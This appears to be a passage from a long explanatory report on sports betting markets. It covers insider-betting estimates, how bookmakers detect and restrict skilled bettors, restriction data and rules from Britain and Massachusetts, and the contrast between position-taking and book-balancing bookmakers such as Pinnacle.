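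Shin (1993), in *Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims*, used bookmakers' prices to estimate the share of bets placed by insiders. Coleman (2007), in *Just How Serious Is Insider Trading?*, reports that the estimate was about 2%, based on 136 British races in 1991. Later estimates were similar or higher. Fingleton and Waldron, in *Optimal Determination of Bookmakers' Betting Odds*, estimated 3.1% to 3.7% for 1,696 Irish races in 1993, and Coleman lists a study of eight sports with estimates from 1.9% to 7.8%.

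Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, argues that these numbers mostly measure the bookmaker's margin. The method assumes that bookmakers make no profit, so it treats the whole margin as compensation for losses to insiders. If a bookmaker with no insider customers charged a 5% margin on an even match, the method would give an insider share of 5%. But real bookmakers make money on their bets. Flutter, which owns Paddy Power, kept 11.8% of stakes at its British and Irish sportsbooks in 2023. Across 84,230 soccer matches, Whelan found a correlation of 0.99 between the estimated insider share and the margin.

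The estimates also imply more winning bettors than seems possible. The soccer average is 3.5% of the money bet. If these "insiders" were people who know the result one time in ten, they would supply 35% of all the money and earn about 11% on it. Starlizard, one of the best-known professional betting firms, reportedly aims to earn 1% to 3%.

Whelan's objection is strongest for major sports, where private information is scarce. British racing in Shin's time did have insiders, including poorly paid stable staff who bet on horses they had helped to train. But part of the margin must have covered the bookmakers' costs, so the 2% figure is at best a rough guess. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) uses Shin's formula to remove the margin from 17,479 sets of odds and gets a median insider share of 1.7%, but that figure is weak evidence of how many insiders there were.

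Whelan also doubts that insiders explain favourite-longshot bias. Shin (1991), in *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders*, derived a "square root rule" from a different model, in which ordinary bettors respond to the odds. If one team is four times as likely to win as the other, the implied probability of its odds is only twice as high. Whelan (2023), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, points out that the share of insiders does not appear in this rule. Insiders make both teams' odds worse by the same proportion, and the bias comes from disagreement among ordinary bettors, as in the Manchester City example. In the 1992 model, insiders cause the bias, but only because it assumes that ordinary bettors ignore the odds.

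### When the market closes

Widening the spread works only if uninformed customers keep trading. If some of them leave, informed orders become a larger share of the total, so the break-even spread widens again and more customers leave. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, where ordinary customers care about the price, no selling price lets the dealer break even once insiders make up 30% of customers. Without trades, private information can't reach the price, so the market stays closed until the insiders leave or the information comes out some other way.

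The bookmaker in Shin's 1991 model also withdraws if there are too many insiders. Whelan calculates this limit, assuming that ordinary bettors' estimates are spread evenly within six percentage points of the true probability and that the bookmaker's costs are 2% of stakes. When insiders hold 2.5% of the money available for betting, the bookmaker can profit only on games where the favourite has more than a 67% chance of winning. At 5%, that chance must exceed 85%, and at higher shares no game is profitable.

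Betting on uneven games survives longer because people who back longshots accept much worse odds, as Burnley's supporters did in the earlier example. This lets the bookmaker recover more of what it loses to insiders.

The calculation is another reason to doubt the high estimates of insider betting. Bookmakers do make money on evenly matched games, so either insiders are rarer than estimated or bookmakers have ways to limit their losses.

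### Four ways to limit the losses

Anyone who posts a price can widen the margin, move the price after each bet, cap the size of every bet, or refuse bets from particular people. The table shows each option for the bookmaker with 100 recreational bettors and two skilled ones, assuming both skilled bettors back the same team.

| What the bookmaker does | Expected profit | Does it need to know who is betting? |
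|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $11.50 | No |
| Cuts the odds on both teams to 1.80 | $250 if every recreational bettor stays | No |
| Cuts the odds on one team to 1.80 after the first $1,000 bet on it | About $62 | No, but it helps |
| Limits every bet to $100 | $102.40 | Only to stop people betting repeatedly |
| Refuses the two skilled bettors | $112.50 | Yes |

A wider margin deters skilled bettors at the expense of recreational ones. At odds of 1.80, the skilled bettors stop betting because they would lose 1% on average, but the recreational bettors' average loss rises from 4.5% to 10%. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an early statement of this logic, that a larger spread reduces losses to informed traders and increases gains from the rest. The gains increase only if enough of the rest keep trading. If fewer than 45 of the 100 recreational bettors stayed, the bookmaker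 would earn less than by keeping the original odds and refusing the two skilled bettors.

A margin built into the price is a weak defence against very well-informed bettors. Someone who wins 60% of the time still makes an average of 8% on their stakes at odds of 1.80, and an insider profits at almost any odds. On a prediction market, a spread of 49 to 51 cents covers the losses to people who know the result only if they place no more than 2% of orders. Bartlett and O'Hara note that a share dealer can usually sell a position after a small loss, whereas traders who post prices on Kalshi typically hold theirs until the event is settled, when a contract is worth either $1 or nothing. The Kalshi traders still make money overall because the people they trade with overpay for Yes contracts.

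Moving the price limits the loss to the first few informed bets, but someone has to lose those bets for the price to improve. The bookmaker must also judge which bets contain information. If it cuts the odds on a team after a large bet from someone who was guessing, it must offer longer odds on the opponent to keep the same margin, and a skilled bettor can take them. Waiting for more evidence also costs money. *On Sticky Bookmaking as a Learning Device in Horse-Racing Betting Markets* (Zhang and Thijssen, 2022) models a bookmaker that gradually learns what informed bettors know, finds this learning costly, and must choose when to change its odds. Knowing who placed a bet makes the decision easier. Whelan notes that Pinnacle and similar firms, which accept skilled bettors, move their odds more after bets from customers who have won in the past.

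A cap on every bet works well in the example because recreational bettors stake only $25 and don't notice it, while the skilled bettors' expected profit falls from $101 to $10.10. But the bookmaker loses business from recreational bettors who like to stake a lot. A customer who guesses and wants to bet $1,000 is worth $45 to the bookmaker, but only $4.50 under a $100 limit. The size of a bet is also useful evidence of what the bettor knows. *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets* (Easley and O'Hara, 1987) models a market in which the size of a trade changes what others think the asset is worth. Bookmakers often keep limits low when they first post their odds, and raise them after early bets have exposed the worst mistakes. A skilled bettor can get around a cap by betting many times or through several accounts, so enforcing it properly requires some knowledge of who is betting.

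Refusing bets from particular people protects the bookmaker without making anyone else's odds worse, but the bookmaker has to identify those people first. It will sometimes turn away a lucky recreational bettor, and it loses the information in the bets it refuses. If those bets would have shown that the price was wrong, the price stays wrong until the bookmaker corrects it using other evidence. Someone who posts an offer on an open market usually can't see who accepts it, so they have only the other three defences.

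## How bookmakers find and restrict skilled bettors

To turn away skilled bettors, a bookmaker has to identify them from their betting records. Checking whether a customer is winning takes a very long time to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose two customers each place 100 equal bets at odds of 1.91. One guesses, and the other picks the winner 55% of the time. Each needs 53 wins to make a profit. The guesser has a 31% chance of doing so, and the skilled bettor has a 31% chance of losing money.

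Bookmakers therefore also look at the odds a customer took, what they bet on and how their account behaves.

### Closing line value

Closing line value is how much better a bettor's odds were than the last odds quoted before the event began. Suppose a customer backs a team at 2.10, and at kick-off the bookmaker is offering 1.91 on both teams. The customer's odds were 9.9% better than the closing odds (2.10/1.91 − 1). After removing the bookmaker's margin, the closing odds imply that each team has an even chance, so the bet had an expected profit of 5% of the stake (0.5 × 2.10 − 1), whether or not the team went on to win.

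This works only if closing odds are good forecasts. They usually are, because by then bookmakers have seen the team news and everyone else's bets. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner, 2017) compared the average closing odds of up to 32 bookmakers with the results of 479,440 soccer matches. Home wins, draws and away wins happened almost exactly as often as the odds implied, after subtracting a steady three to six percentage points, which is roughly the bookmakers' margin.

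Bookmakers can detect skill sooner from closing line value than from profit because closing line value leaves out the luck of the result. A $1 bet at 2.10 either makes $1.10 or loses $1, so a bookmaker would need about 1,800 bets to be reasonably sure that an average profit of 5% was not luck (two standard errors above zero). If the customer's odds were on average 5% better than the fair closing odds, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 16 bets would give equally strong evidence.

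The measure is less useful for bets that few people make, because the odds on them may not move at all before the event. A customer who regularly spots mistakes in those odds can make money without ever beating the closing line.

### Other signs of a skilled bettor

Since June 2026, Massachusetts has required bookmakers to tell customers why they limit their bets, and the explanations show what else the firms look for. DraftKings has cited attempts to exploit delays in live odds, and Fanatics has cited "potential arbitrage positions", according to Edelstein's *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They’re Limited* (2026). FanDuel has mentioned "pricing inefficiencies and/or market timing" and BetMGM "low-volume or unusual markets", according to Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*.

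Live odds lag slightly behind the game. A customer whose data feed is a few seconds faster than the bookmaker's can bet on a team that has just scored and still get the odds from before the goal. Odds can also be out of date before a game, for example when a customer learns of an injury before the bookmaker's traders do.

Traders pay less attention to unusual markets, such as the number of corners in a lower-division soccer match, so mistakes in the odds last longer. Recreational bettors rarely stake much on these markets, so a large bet stands out.

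Arbitrage bettors back every outcome, each at a different bookmaker. If one bookmaker offers 2.10 on Toronto and another offers 2.05 on Baltimore, betting $494 on Toronto and $506 on Baltimore returns $1,037 whichever team wins. The bettor doesn't need to predict the result. But at least one of the bookmakers is offering odds that are too long, and it loses money on average, just as it would to someone with a good model. The other bookmaker may be making money from the same customer.

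Bonuses attract a similar kind of customer. Suppose a bookmaker gives a new customer a $50 bonus bet, which pays the winnings but not the stake. The bonus would win $12.50 on a favourite at 1.25 but $200 on an outsider at 5.00. The customer can use it on the outsider and bet $160 on the favourite at 1.25 with another bookmaker. They make $40 if the favourite wins, and also if the outsider wins, because the $200 covers the lost $160. The profit is slightly less once the second bookmaker's margin is included. Bookmakers offer bonuses to gain regular customers, so they watch for people who take bonuses and do little else.

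Bookmakers also look for links between accounts, such as a shared device or payment card, or a habit of making the same bets at the same time. Fanatics linked the customer's bets to "a network of restricted users that signal potential arbitrage positions" in most of its notices covered in Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain*.

An unskilled customer can show some of these signs. Someone who follows a skilled friend's tips will place the same bets as the friend, and someone who always shops for the longest odds will often beat the closing line without knowing anything about the sport. BetMGM's deputy general counsel accepted that the firm's reviews can classify a self-described casual bettor as an "advantage player", its term for skilled customers, according to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2024).

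### From lower stakes to closed accounts

Bookmakers usually restrict a skilled bettor by cutting the customer's stake factor, which is the share of the normal maximum bet that the customer can place. If the normal maximum on a game is $5,000, a customer with a stake factor of 1% can bet $50. Vixio's *Massachusetts Regulators Question Wager Limits Imposed By Sportsbooks* describes an example that regulators heard, in which a customer tries to bet $1,000 and the sportsbook accepts only $20. Bookmakers also raise stake factors for customers whose business they want.

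A bookmaker can also bar a customer from particular markets, such as horse racing, while still accepting other bets. It can delay a bet for a trader to review. In live betting, a delay of a few seconds gives the bookmaker time to reject the bet if the score changes. It can also set the stake factor to zero, which leaves the account open but prevents the customer from betting, or close the account.

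### An experiment with real accounts

Kaunitz and colleagues faced several of these measures when they tested a soccer betting strategy with their own money. They treated the average odds across bookmakers as the best available forecast and looked for any bookmaker offering much longer odds than the others.

They bet whenever the highest odds on offer were above 1/(p − 0.05), where p is one divided by the average odds. For example, if the average odds on a home win are 2.00, p is 50%, and they would bet only at odds above 1/0.45, or 2.22. In their data, home wins happened about 3.4 percentage points less often than the average odds implied, so the home team's real chance of winning is about 46.6%. A bet at 2.22 therefore has an expected profit of about 3.5%.

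| Test | Bets | Profit with $50 stakes | Reported return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with closing odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | $98,865 | 3.5% |
| Simulation with odds from one to five hours before kick-off, September 2015 to February 2016 | 6,994 | $34,932 | 9.9% |
| Practice bets at live odds, March to April 2016 | 407 | $1,128.50 | 5.5% |
| Real bets, April to September 2016 | 265 | $957.50 | 8.5% |

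The first result somewhat overstates how well the strategy works, because the researchers chose 0.05 after seeing which values worked best on the same matches. The other tests used new matches. The strategy also did much better than betting at random on the longest odds available, which lost 3.3% in the first simulation and made 0.2% in the second. The reported return on the real bets doesn't quite match the stakes, since a profit of $957.50 is 7.2% of 265 stakes of $50. Bookmakers may have accepted smaller stakes on some of these bets.

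The researchers used the practice bets to check whether the odds were really available. About 30% of the time, the bookmaker had already changed them before the researchers looked at its site. The simulation still showed a profit after they discarded 30% of its matches at random.

The practice and real bets together made 6.2%, but the record was far too short to prove skill. Random betting would have done at least as well about one time in eleven. Still, within a few months of the first real bet, some bookmakers began holding bets for "manual inspection", and they often refused a $50 bet or offered to accept less. William Hill would take about $24 on one bet, Interwetten $11.11 on another, Betway $10.45 and Sportingbet $1.25.

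The researchers spread their 265 bets over several bookmakers, so each firm saw only part of a record that was already too short to separate skill from luck. The firms were probably reacting to the odds the researchers took, which were by design well above the market average on every bet. A bookmaker can detect this by comparing the odds on each bet with the market average.

Kaunitz and colleagues gave up after bookmakers limited their bets. Limits reduce a bettor's total profit and probably also the average return per bet, because a bookmaker is likely to refuse the best bets and accept the worse ones. Kaunitz and colleagues called the market "rigged" because of these limits, and did not accuse anyone of tampering with odds or results.

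### How many accounts bookmakers restrict

Britain's Gambling Commission asked some of the largest online bookmakers about accounts that had placed at least one bet in 2024. *Commercial restrictions by betting operators* (Rhodes, 2025) reports that the firms had restricted 643,779 of 14,923,840 accounts, or 4.31%, for commercial reasons. The share varied a lot between bookmakers.

Bookmakers had applied stake factors to 62% of the restricted accounts and closed 52%. They had withdrawn betting from 19% without closing the account and barred 6% from particular markets. These shares total more than 100% because one account can have several restrictions, and bookmakers often cut a customer's stakes before closing the account.

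Most of the stake factors were very low:

| Share of the normal maximum bet allowed | Share of accounts with a stake factor restriction |
|---|---|
| 90% to just under 100% | 6.0% |
| 50% to 89% | 7.5% |
| 10% to 49% | 29.4% |
| 1% to 9% | 36.2% |
| Above zero, up to 1% | 22.4% |

The column adds up to slightly more than 100% because some bookmakers counted an account twice. Nearly three-fifths of these customers could bet less than a tenth of the normal maximum. Someone who stakes £5 may never notice a stake factor of 1% on a major match, but someone who stakes £500 will notice it at once.

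Over the lifetime of the account, 46.8% of restricted accounts were in profit, compared with 25.4% of all active accounts. These figures imply that bookmakers had restricted about 8% of the accounts in profit and 3% of those in loss. Most winning customers therefore had no restriction, which makes sense, since many of them had been lucky over a few bets.

In the British figures, 51.3% of restricted accounts had lost money. Some of these customers may be skilled but unlucky, or may have offset their losses with wins at other bookmakers, as arbitrage bettors do. Others may have given the bookmaker no reason for concern, but the figures don't separate these groups.

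Massachusetts's regulator tested the link with skill more directly by asking its licensed bookmakers for the stake factor and closing line value of every customer whose stake factor differed from the default. According to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025), customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have a lower limit, and those who did not were more likely to have a higher one. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to have VIP status. The analysis did not cover other possible reasons for a limit, such as how much a customer bets.

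Bookmakers had limited an average of 0.64% of their Massachusetts accounts by December 2024. About 70% of the limited accounts could bet less than a quarter of the default maximum, including 13% that could bet less than 1% of it. When the commission compared each customer's figures six months apart, most stake factors had not changed, even where the customer's closing line value had changed substantially.

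The Massachusetts share is far below the British one partly because the two regulators counted differently. The British figure includes closed accounts and excludes customers who placed no bets that year. Massachusetts asked for the number of registered customers, which would include many who no longer bet. But stake factors alone affected 2.68% of British accounts, so the difference in counting may not explain the whole gap.

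Little is publicly known about how bookmakers use AI in these decisions. The Massachusetts commission asked them in April 2025 whether they use it to set stake factors. In October 2026, it asked how they use AI in decisions about risk and accounts (Mullan, 2026, *Massachusetts Sets AI Disclosure Deadline For Sportsbooks*). The commission keeps the answers confidential.

### Why bettors report far more restrictions

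Surveys of bettors give very different results. The Racing Post, a British horse racing and betting newspaper, surveyed almost 10,000 bettors and reported the results in *Betting account restrictions on the rise*. Of those surveyed, 31.9% said a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts in the past 12 months, up from 25.6% in 2023. Including earlier restrictions, the figure was 43.6%.

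The gap is partly due to who answered the survey. Readers of a racing newspaper tend to bet more often and know more about betting than the people in the official data, which include those who bet once a year on the Grand National. People who have had trouble with bookmakers also have more reason to fill in a survey about betting.

The figures also differ because the regulator counted accounts and the newspaper counted people. Someone with eight accounts, each with an independent 4.31% chance of being restricted, has a 30% chance of having at least one restricted. The chances are not really independent, because a customer who worries one bookmaker probably worries others too, so the difference in counting explains only part of the gap.

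Respondents may also have counted limits that bookmakers impose after checking whether a customer can afford to bet. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* points out that the regulator's figures exclude these limits. The two sources could both be right, because restrictions affect a small share of accounts but a large share of keen bettors.

### Betting through other people's accounts

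A customer limited to $5 bets can get around the limit by using someone else's account, which British regulators call "multi-accounting". Rhodes worries that restrictions encourage this and that it weakens controls meant to prevent crime, protect customers and spot suspicious betting. If a bet is in a friend's name, investigators of a fixed match will see the wrong person, and the bookmaker will check the wrong person's record for signs of problem gambling.

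Bookmakers look for shared devices and similar bets partly to catch proxy betting, which means placing bets on another person's behalf. Massachusetts also bans the practice. In August 2026, the media personality Bill Simmons said on his podcast that he had placed bets on his FanDuel account through someone who was in the state. *FanDuel Voided Bill Simmons's Bets After He Admitted Proxy Betting* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that FanDuel cancelled the bets. *Massachusetts Sends FanDuel to Hearing Over Simmons Proxy Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that there were 22 bets, worth $21,800 in total, and that the regulator has since ordered a hearing. The case, which came to light because Simmons discussed it publicly, was about the account holder's location rather than a betting limit, but it shows how easily one person can place bets for another.

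### The argument over limits

Bookmakers describe limits as a normal part of setting prices. When the Massachusetts Gaming Commission invited them to a public discussion of limits in May 2024, only Bally Bet attended, according to Ifrah Law's *Massachusetts Gaming Commission Signals Intent to Regulate Sports Wagering Limits*. Vixio's *Operators No-Show At Massachusetts Roundtable On Wagering Limits* reports that DraftKings wrote that a meaningful discussion would reveal confidential information about how it manages risk, and that FanDuel compared its risk management to setting prices. All seven licensed bookmakers came to a second meeting that September, where they argued that limits affect very few customers. BetMGM said it limits about 1% of its customers, according to Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Operators Discuss When They Limit Bettors*.

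Bookmakers' main argument for limiting bettors is that if they had to accept every bet, a few people could win large sums from each mistaken price. DraftKings and Penn Entertainment warn investors in their annual reports that changes to the rules on limiting could hurt their business, according to Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Operators Agree To Limits Talk, Commission Unsure*.

Bookmakers also argue that many of the customers they limit are combining odds from different firms, collecting bonuses or exploiting slow data rather than forecasting results. Another argument for limits is integrity, since a large bet on an obscure event may come from an insider, and a low limit caps what a corrupt player can earn from it.

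Ordinary customers might also be worse off if bookmakers had to accept everyone. Dorson (2025) reported in *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* that Dustin Gouker, a consultant to the Massachusetts commission, expected bookmakers to respond with fewer markets, worse odds and smaller promotions. Gouker pointed to Illinois, where a tax on each bet led some bookmakers to add surcharges and others to set minimum stakes, though he said the comparison was not exact.

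Bettors reply that they are only accepting odds the bookmaker chose to advertise. Kaunitz and colleagues compare restricting skilled bettors to bait advertising, in which a shop promotes a bargain it does not intend to sell. The comparison is imperfect because shops do ration bargains, though a shop that allows one per customer applies the rule to everybody. One respondent to the Racing Post survey complained that a firm would offer 10/1 on the golfer Rory McIlroy to his wife and son but not to him.

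The Massachusetts data support the complaint that bookmakers treat customers unequally, since bookmakers lower limits for people who choose good bets and raise them for people who don't. Jordan Maynard, who chairs the commission, worried that limiting customers who play by the rules would push them towards illegal bookmakers (New England Public Media, 2024). British regulators have the same worry.

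The arguments about bonuses and slow data are sound but narrow. A bookmaker can withhold bonuses from people who exploit them and delay live bets without limiting how much a customer can bet on next Sunday's game. The argument about ordinary customers' odds holds only where bookmakers compete on price. The liability argument is the strongest, and it applies to any customer whose bets are expected to win, even if they bet honestly.

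### What the law requires

British law lets bookmakers restrict customers for being good at betting. Rhodes writes that gambling has no "universal service obligation", so a firm can refuse customers for commercial reasons as long as it doesn't discriminate on grounds such as race or sex. The commission expects bookmakers to tell customers, before taking any deposit, how, when and why they might restrict an account, and in 2025 it was looking for ways to improve this.

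Massachusetts also allows limits, but on June 1, 2026 it became the first American state to require bookmakers to explain them. Bookmakers must give timely notice, "a specific explanation" and a list of the markets affected (Massachusetts Gaming Commission, *Revised Notice of Public Hearing*, 2026). According to *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You’ll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026), the commission intends to give bookmakers 48 hours to send the notice and to require another each time they cut the limit further. They must also write to customers they limited years ago and keep the notices for the regulator to audit. One bookmaker suggested "due to a business decision" as an explanation, but commissioners ruled it out.

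The first notices were only slightly more specific. DraftKings told one customer that it had seen activity "indicative of indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency". Another customer's notice also repeated "indicative of", so the company was evidently using a template. A customer who receives a notice like this learns roughly what type of betting the bookmaker objects to, but not which bets prompted the limit or how to get it lifted.

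Straight to the Point's *Take It To The Limit* says bookmakers told the regulator they had limited the vast majority of these customers for violations. But several notices gave little more reason than that the customer had taken an overly generous price, which breaks no law.

Several bettors reported that bookmakers had closed their accounts instead of sending a notice. The commission said that it had not written the rule with closures in mind and would act if they became a common substitute for notices. *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses* (Mullan, 2026) describes a memo in which commission staff alleged that Fanatics did not notify 132 customers whose bets it limited between July 29 and September 7, 2026. The papers for the November meeting where the case was discussed did not announce a penalty.

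Australia goes further, but only for horse racing. Minimum-bet rules require bookmakers to accept any customer's bet up to a stated amount of winnings, though they can refuse anything above it. New South Wales set the amount at A$2,000 for city races when it introduced its rule in 2014. This guaranteed a customer a bet of A$2,000 at odds of 2.00, or A$200 at 11.00. A customer who bet A$2,000 at odds of 2.00 with a 5% advantage would cost the bookmaker an average of A$100 per race.

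Such a rule is a good test of the claim that limits keep odds better for everyone else. If the claim is true, bookmakers' margins on racing should have risen once the rule took effect, but nobody seems to have published a careful measurement of whether they did. A Massachusetts commissioner asked about the Australian approach at the 2025 hearing, but the state chose disclosure instead. At the same hearing, Gouker recommended letting in betting exchanges and bookmakers that already accept skilled customers.

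## Bookmakers that accept skilled bettors

Some bookmakers accept skilled bettors. These bookmakers face the same adverse selection as the firms that limit bettors, so turning skilled bettors away is a business choice.

The choice of whether to accept skilled bettors became pressing when betting moved online. Whelan (2026) explains in *The Past and Present of Betting Markets* that bookmakers could suddenly take bets from anyone in the world, including people like Bill Benter and Alan Woods, whose computer models had won tens of millions on Hong Kong horse racing. No bookmaker lost money to them there because Hong Kong used pool betting, but their winnings showed what good modelling could do.

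*New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets* (Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues) divides bookmakers into two types, position-taking and book-balancing. Position-taking bookmakers, such as Ladbrokes, William Hill and Bet365, rarely change their odds, accept the risk of the result and restrict skilled bettors. Book-balancing bookmakers, such as Pinnacle and the Asian firm SBOBet, often move their odds in response to bets, work on thin margins and accept skilled bettors. Bettors call the first type "soft" and the second "sharp".

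A 2016 Guardian report, which Grant and colleagues quote, describes an extreme case of the first approach. A customer deposited £30,000 with Bet365 and lost £23,000 on horse races in a day, and the firm raised her maximum bet. The next day she won £47,000 with the rest of her money, and the firm cut her maximum bet on racing to £1. A book-balancing bookmaker would have accepted her next bet and, if it thought she was well informed, changed the odds.

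### Paying for information with small bets

Suppose a bookmaker that balances its book opens a baseball game at odds of 1.95 on each team, so someone who guesses loses 2.5% of their stake on average. It lets everyone bet up to $1,000. The home team's real chance of winning is 55%, but the bookmaker doesn't know this.

A skilled bettor stakes $1,000 on the home team, with an expected profit of $72.50. The bookmaker treats the bet as evidence and moves its odds to 1.85 on the home team and 2.06 on the visitors, which leaves its margin unchanged. A second skilled bettor stakes $1,000 at 1.85, with an expected profit of $17.50, and the bookmaker moves its odds again, to 1.77 and 2.17. After removing the margin, these odds imply a 55% chance that the home team wins. Skilled bettors can no longer expect a profit, and other bettors lose about 2.5% of their stakes on average, whichever team they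 choose.

The bookmaker then raises the limit to $50,000 for everybody. The information cost it $90, which it expects to earn back from the next $3,600 in bets. If it had opened with the $50,000 limit, the first skilled bettor alone could have cost it $3,625.

Bill Krackomberger, a long-time sports bettor whom Whelan quotes, thinks firms that ban winners should do something similar. He advises them to accept a smaller bet and "use it to move your line".

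The term "book-balancing" is slightly misleading, because the bookmaker in the example took $2,000 on the home team and nothing on the visitors, and it moved its odds in response to the information in those bets. Grant and colleagues describe such firms as avoiding all risk on the result, but they couldn't check whether the books balanced because they had only the odds and the firms' own statements, not records of how much customers staked.

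A bookmaker with a thin margin profits only if customers bet a lot. Grant and colleagues put the margin of book-balancing firms at about 2% on Asian handicaps. A firm that kept 2% of stakes would need about six times as much betting to earn the same revenue as one that kept 11.8%, as Flutter did in Britain and Ireland. Pinnacle's Mirio Mella told SBC News (2017) that the firm, like the betting exchanges, depends on a high volume of bets. Book-balancing firms keep costs down by having no betting shops and spending little on advertising.

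These bookmakers also avoid high taxes. Whelan says the model is hard to sustain for a firm that pays tax on its profits, so most of them are based outside the European Union. A tax on stakes would hurt them even more, since a 1% tax would take half of a 2% margin but only an eighth of an 8% margin. These firms are unlicensed in many countries, although bettors there can often reach them through brokers. Tax and licensing rules may therefore partly explain why firms that restrict skilled bettors dominate many legal markets.

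### Whether Pinnacle still welcomes winners

In its "Winners Welcome" policy, which Grant and colleagues quote, Pinnacle stated: "We do not limit, discriminate or close accounts of successful players". The company gave three reasons: it wanted as much betting as possible, whether or not the customers were profitable; it needed skilled customers to help make its odds more accurate; and it trusted its traders to manage the odds rather than the players.

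Pinnacle still seems to accept skilled bettors. For *Sharpest Sportsbooks* (2026), iGamingFirms checked the operators' own pages in November 2026 and found that Pinnacle still describes itself as one of the few online bookmakers that welcome arbitrage betting. In lectures from spring 2026, Whelan likewise says that bookmakers of this kind don't limit or close even the most successful accounts. Britain's regulator counted restricted accounts, but neither of these sources did, so the evidence is mostly Pinnacle's own statements and its reputation.

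A bookmaker that accepts everyone may still limit the size of their bets. Pinnacle caps a customer's winnings from multiple bets at $250,000 a day. A published limit may also not apply to every customer. Caesars, an American sportsbook, states a maximum bet of $1 million, but its rules allow it to change this for a particular customer after an internal review.

Few Americans can use Pinnacle legally. It is licensed in Anjouan, an island in the Comoros, and its terms exclude US residents. Circa Sports, which iGamingFirms names alongside Pinnacle as a benchmark for accurate odds, offers its app in Nevada and five other states.

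### When the two kinds of bookmaker disagree

Grant and colleagues studied 2,132 matches from the 2012–13 season in six major European soccer leagues. They checked SBOBet's and Ladbrokes' odds at nine points in the 24 hours before kick-off. SBOBet's odds had changed since the previous check 77% of the time, compared with 12.4% of the time for Ladbrokes.

If one bookmaker's odds follow the latest bets and another's barely move, the two will sometimes differ enough for arbitrage. To find such cases, the researchers wrote a program that collected seven bookmakers' odds within 30 seconds of each other in the last two hours before kick-off. It then searched the home-draw-away and Asian handicap odds for sets of bets that would make the same profit whatever the result.

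It found such a set in 545 matches, about a quarter of the total. The average guaranteed profit was 1.38%, so someone who staked $1,000 on each of these matches would have made about $7,500 over the season. The table shows which kind of bookmaker the bettor would have needed for each team.

| Bet on the favourite | Bet on the other team | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Position-taking bookmaker | Book-balancing bookmaker | 277 |
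| Book-balancing bookmaker | Position-taking bookmaker | 181 |
| Position-taking bookmaker | Position-taking bookmaker | 41 |
| Book-balancing bookmaker | Book-balancing bookmaker | 46 |

About half of the arbitrage opportunities required backing the favourite with a position-taking bookmaker and the other team with a book-balancing one. More than 90% required at least one bet with a position-taking firm. If all of those firms had restricted a bettor, that bettor could have used at most 46 opportunities. One position-taking firm, Stan James, often offered odds far from everyone else's, and excluding it leaves fewer than 300 opportunities in total.

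The arbitrage profits would have come from the position-taking bookmakers. With smaller stakes on longshots, to stop a few lucky wins from dominating the result, bets at these bookmakers made an average of 4%. Bets at book-balancing bookmakers lost an average of 4.7%, roughly what a customer who chose at random would expect to lose. Pinnacle can welcome arbitrage bettors because it makes about as much money from them as from anyone else. The bettors would have made more on average by betting only with the position-taking firms, but their profit would no longer have been guaranteed.

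In most markets, traders close gaps like these by buying where the price is low and selling where it is high. Position-taking bookmakers cut off the customers who would do this, so they can leave their odds unchanged. They could also correct their odds without taking the bets, by copying Pinnacle's and SBOBet's odds, which are public.

Grant and colleagues suspect that firms offer some of the generous odds deliberately, to attract customers and help identify skilled ones, who tend to bet only when the odds are too long. Pinnacle says firms limit arbitrage bettors because the firms post bad odds or can't move them fast enough. Both explanations could be true. In the 545 matches, a position-taking firm had the best odds on the favourite 318 times and on the other team 222 times. This fits the first explanation, since recreational bettors prefer favourites.

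The researchers didn't place any bets, so they couldn't show that restrictions would have stopped them. Kaunitz and colleagues provide some of that evidence, because bookmakers began refusing their $50 bets within months.

### Generous odds for chosen customers

In *Inter-market Arbitrage in Betting* (2013), Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch proposed that a bookmaker can safely offer generous odds because it can choose its customers. Suppose it offers 2.10 on a team with an even chance of winning. A new customer who stakes $20 costs it $1 on average. If one in 20 of these customers stays and loses $50 over the following year, the bookmaker earns an average of $2.50 per new customer, more than the offer cost. A skilled bettor who stakes $1,000 costs it $50 on average each time and has no reason to make the losing bets that would recover the money. The offer therefore works only if the bookmaker can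 keep such bets small.

Franck and his co-authors compared bookmakers' odds with Betfair's on 12,782 European soccer matches between 2004 and 2011. A bettor using only bookmakers could arbitrage 0.8% of matches, but one who could also back a team with a bookmaker and lay it on Betfair could arbitrage 19.2%. The bets with bookmakers made about 7%, while the bets on Betfair roughly broke even.

Grant and colleagues doubt that bettors could have used all of these opportunities. The bookmakers' odds had no time stamps, so the two prices may not have been available at the same time. Some of the Betfair offers were from as early as two days before kick-off, when customers can stake very little there. Grant and colleagues' own data avoid the timing problem and still show frequent price gaps, but between two kinds of bookmaker rather than between bookmakers and an exchange.

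### Two prices for the same match

Position-taking and book-balancing bookmakers differ in so many ways that simply comparing them can't show which difference affects the odds. Hegarty and Whelan narrowed the question by comparing two kinds of bet on the same 84,230 soccer matches. Position-taking firms dominate home-draw-away betting, while book-balancing firms take most of their soccer bets as Asian handicaps.

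Asian handicap odds are harder to convert into probabilities. If the stronger team has a one-goal handicap and wins by exactly one goal, the bookmaker refunds all bets, so there are three possible outcomes but only two odds. Hegarty and Whelan used the historical share of refunds, about 28% for whole-goal handicaps, as the probability of a refund. They found that the odds on a match did not help predict a refund.

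| | Home-draw-away | Asian handicap |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss that the odds implied | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| Average loss in practice | 7.8% | 3.6% |
| Average loss on bets with about a 26% chance | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| Average loss on bets with about a 48% chance | 6.1% | 4.1% |

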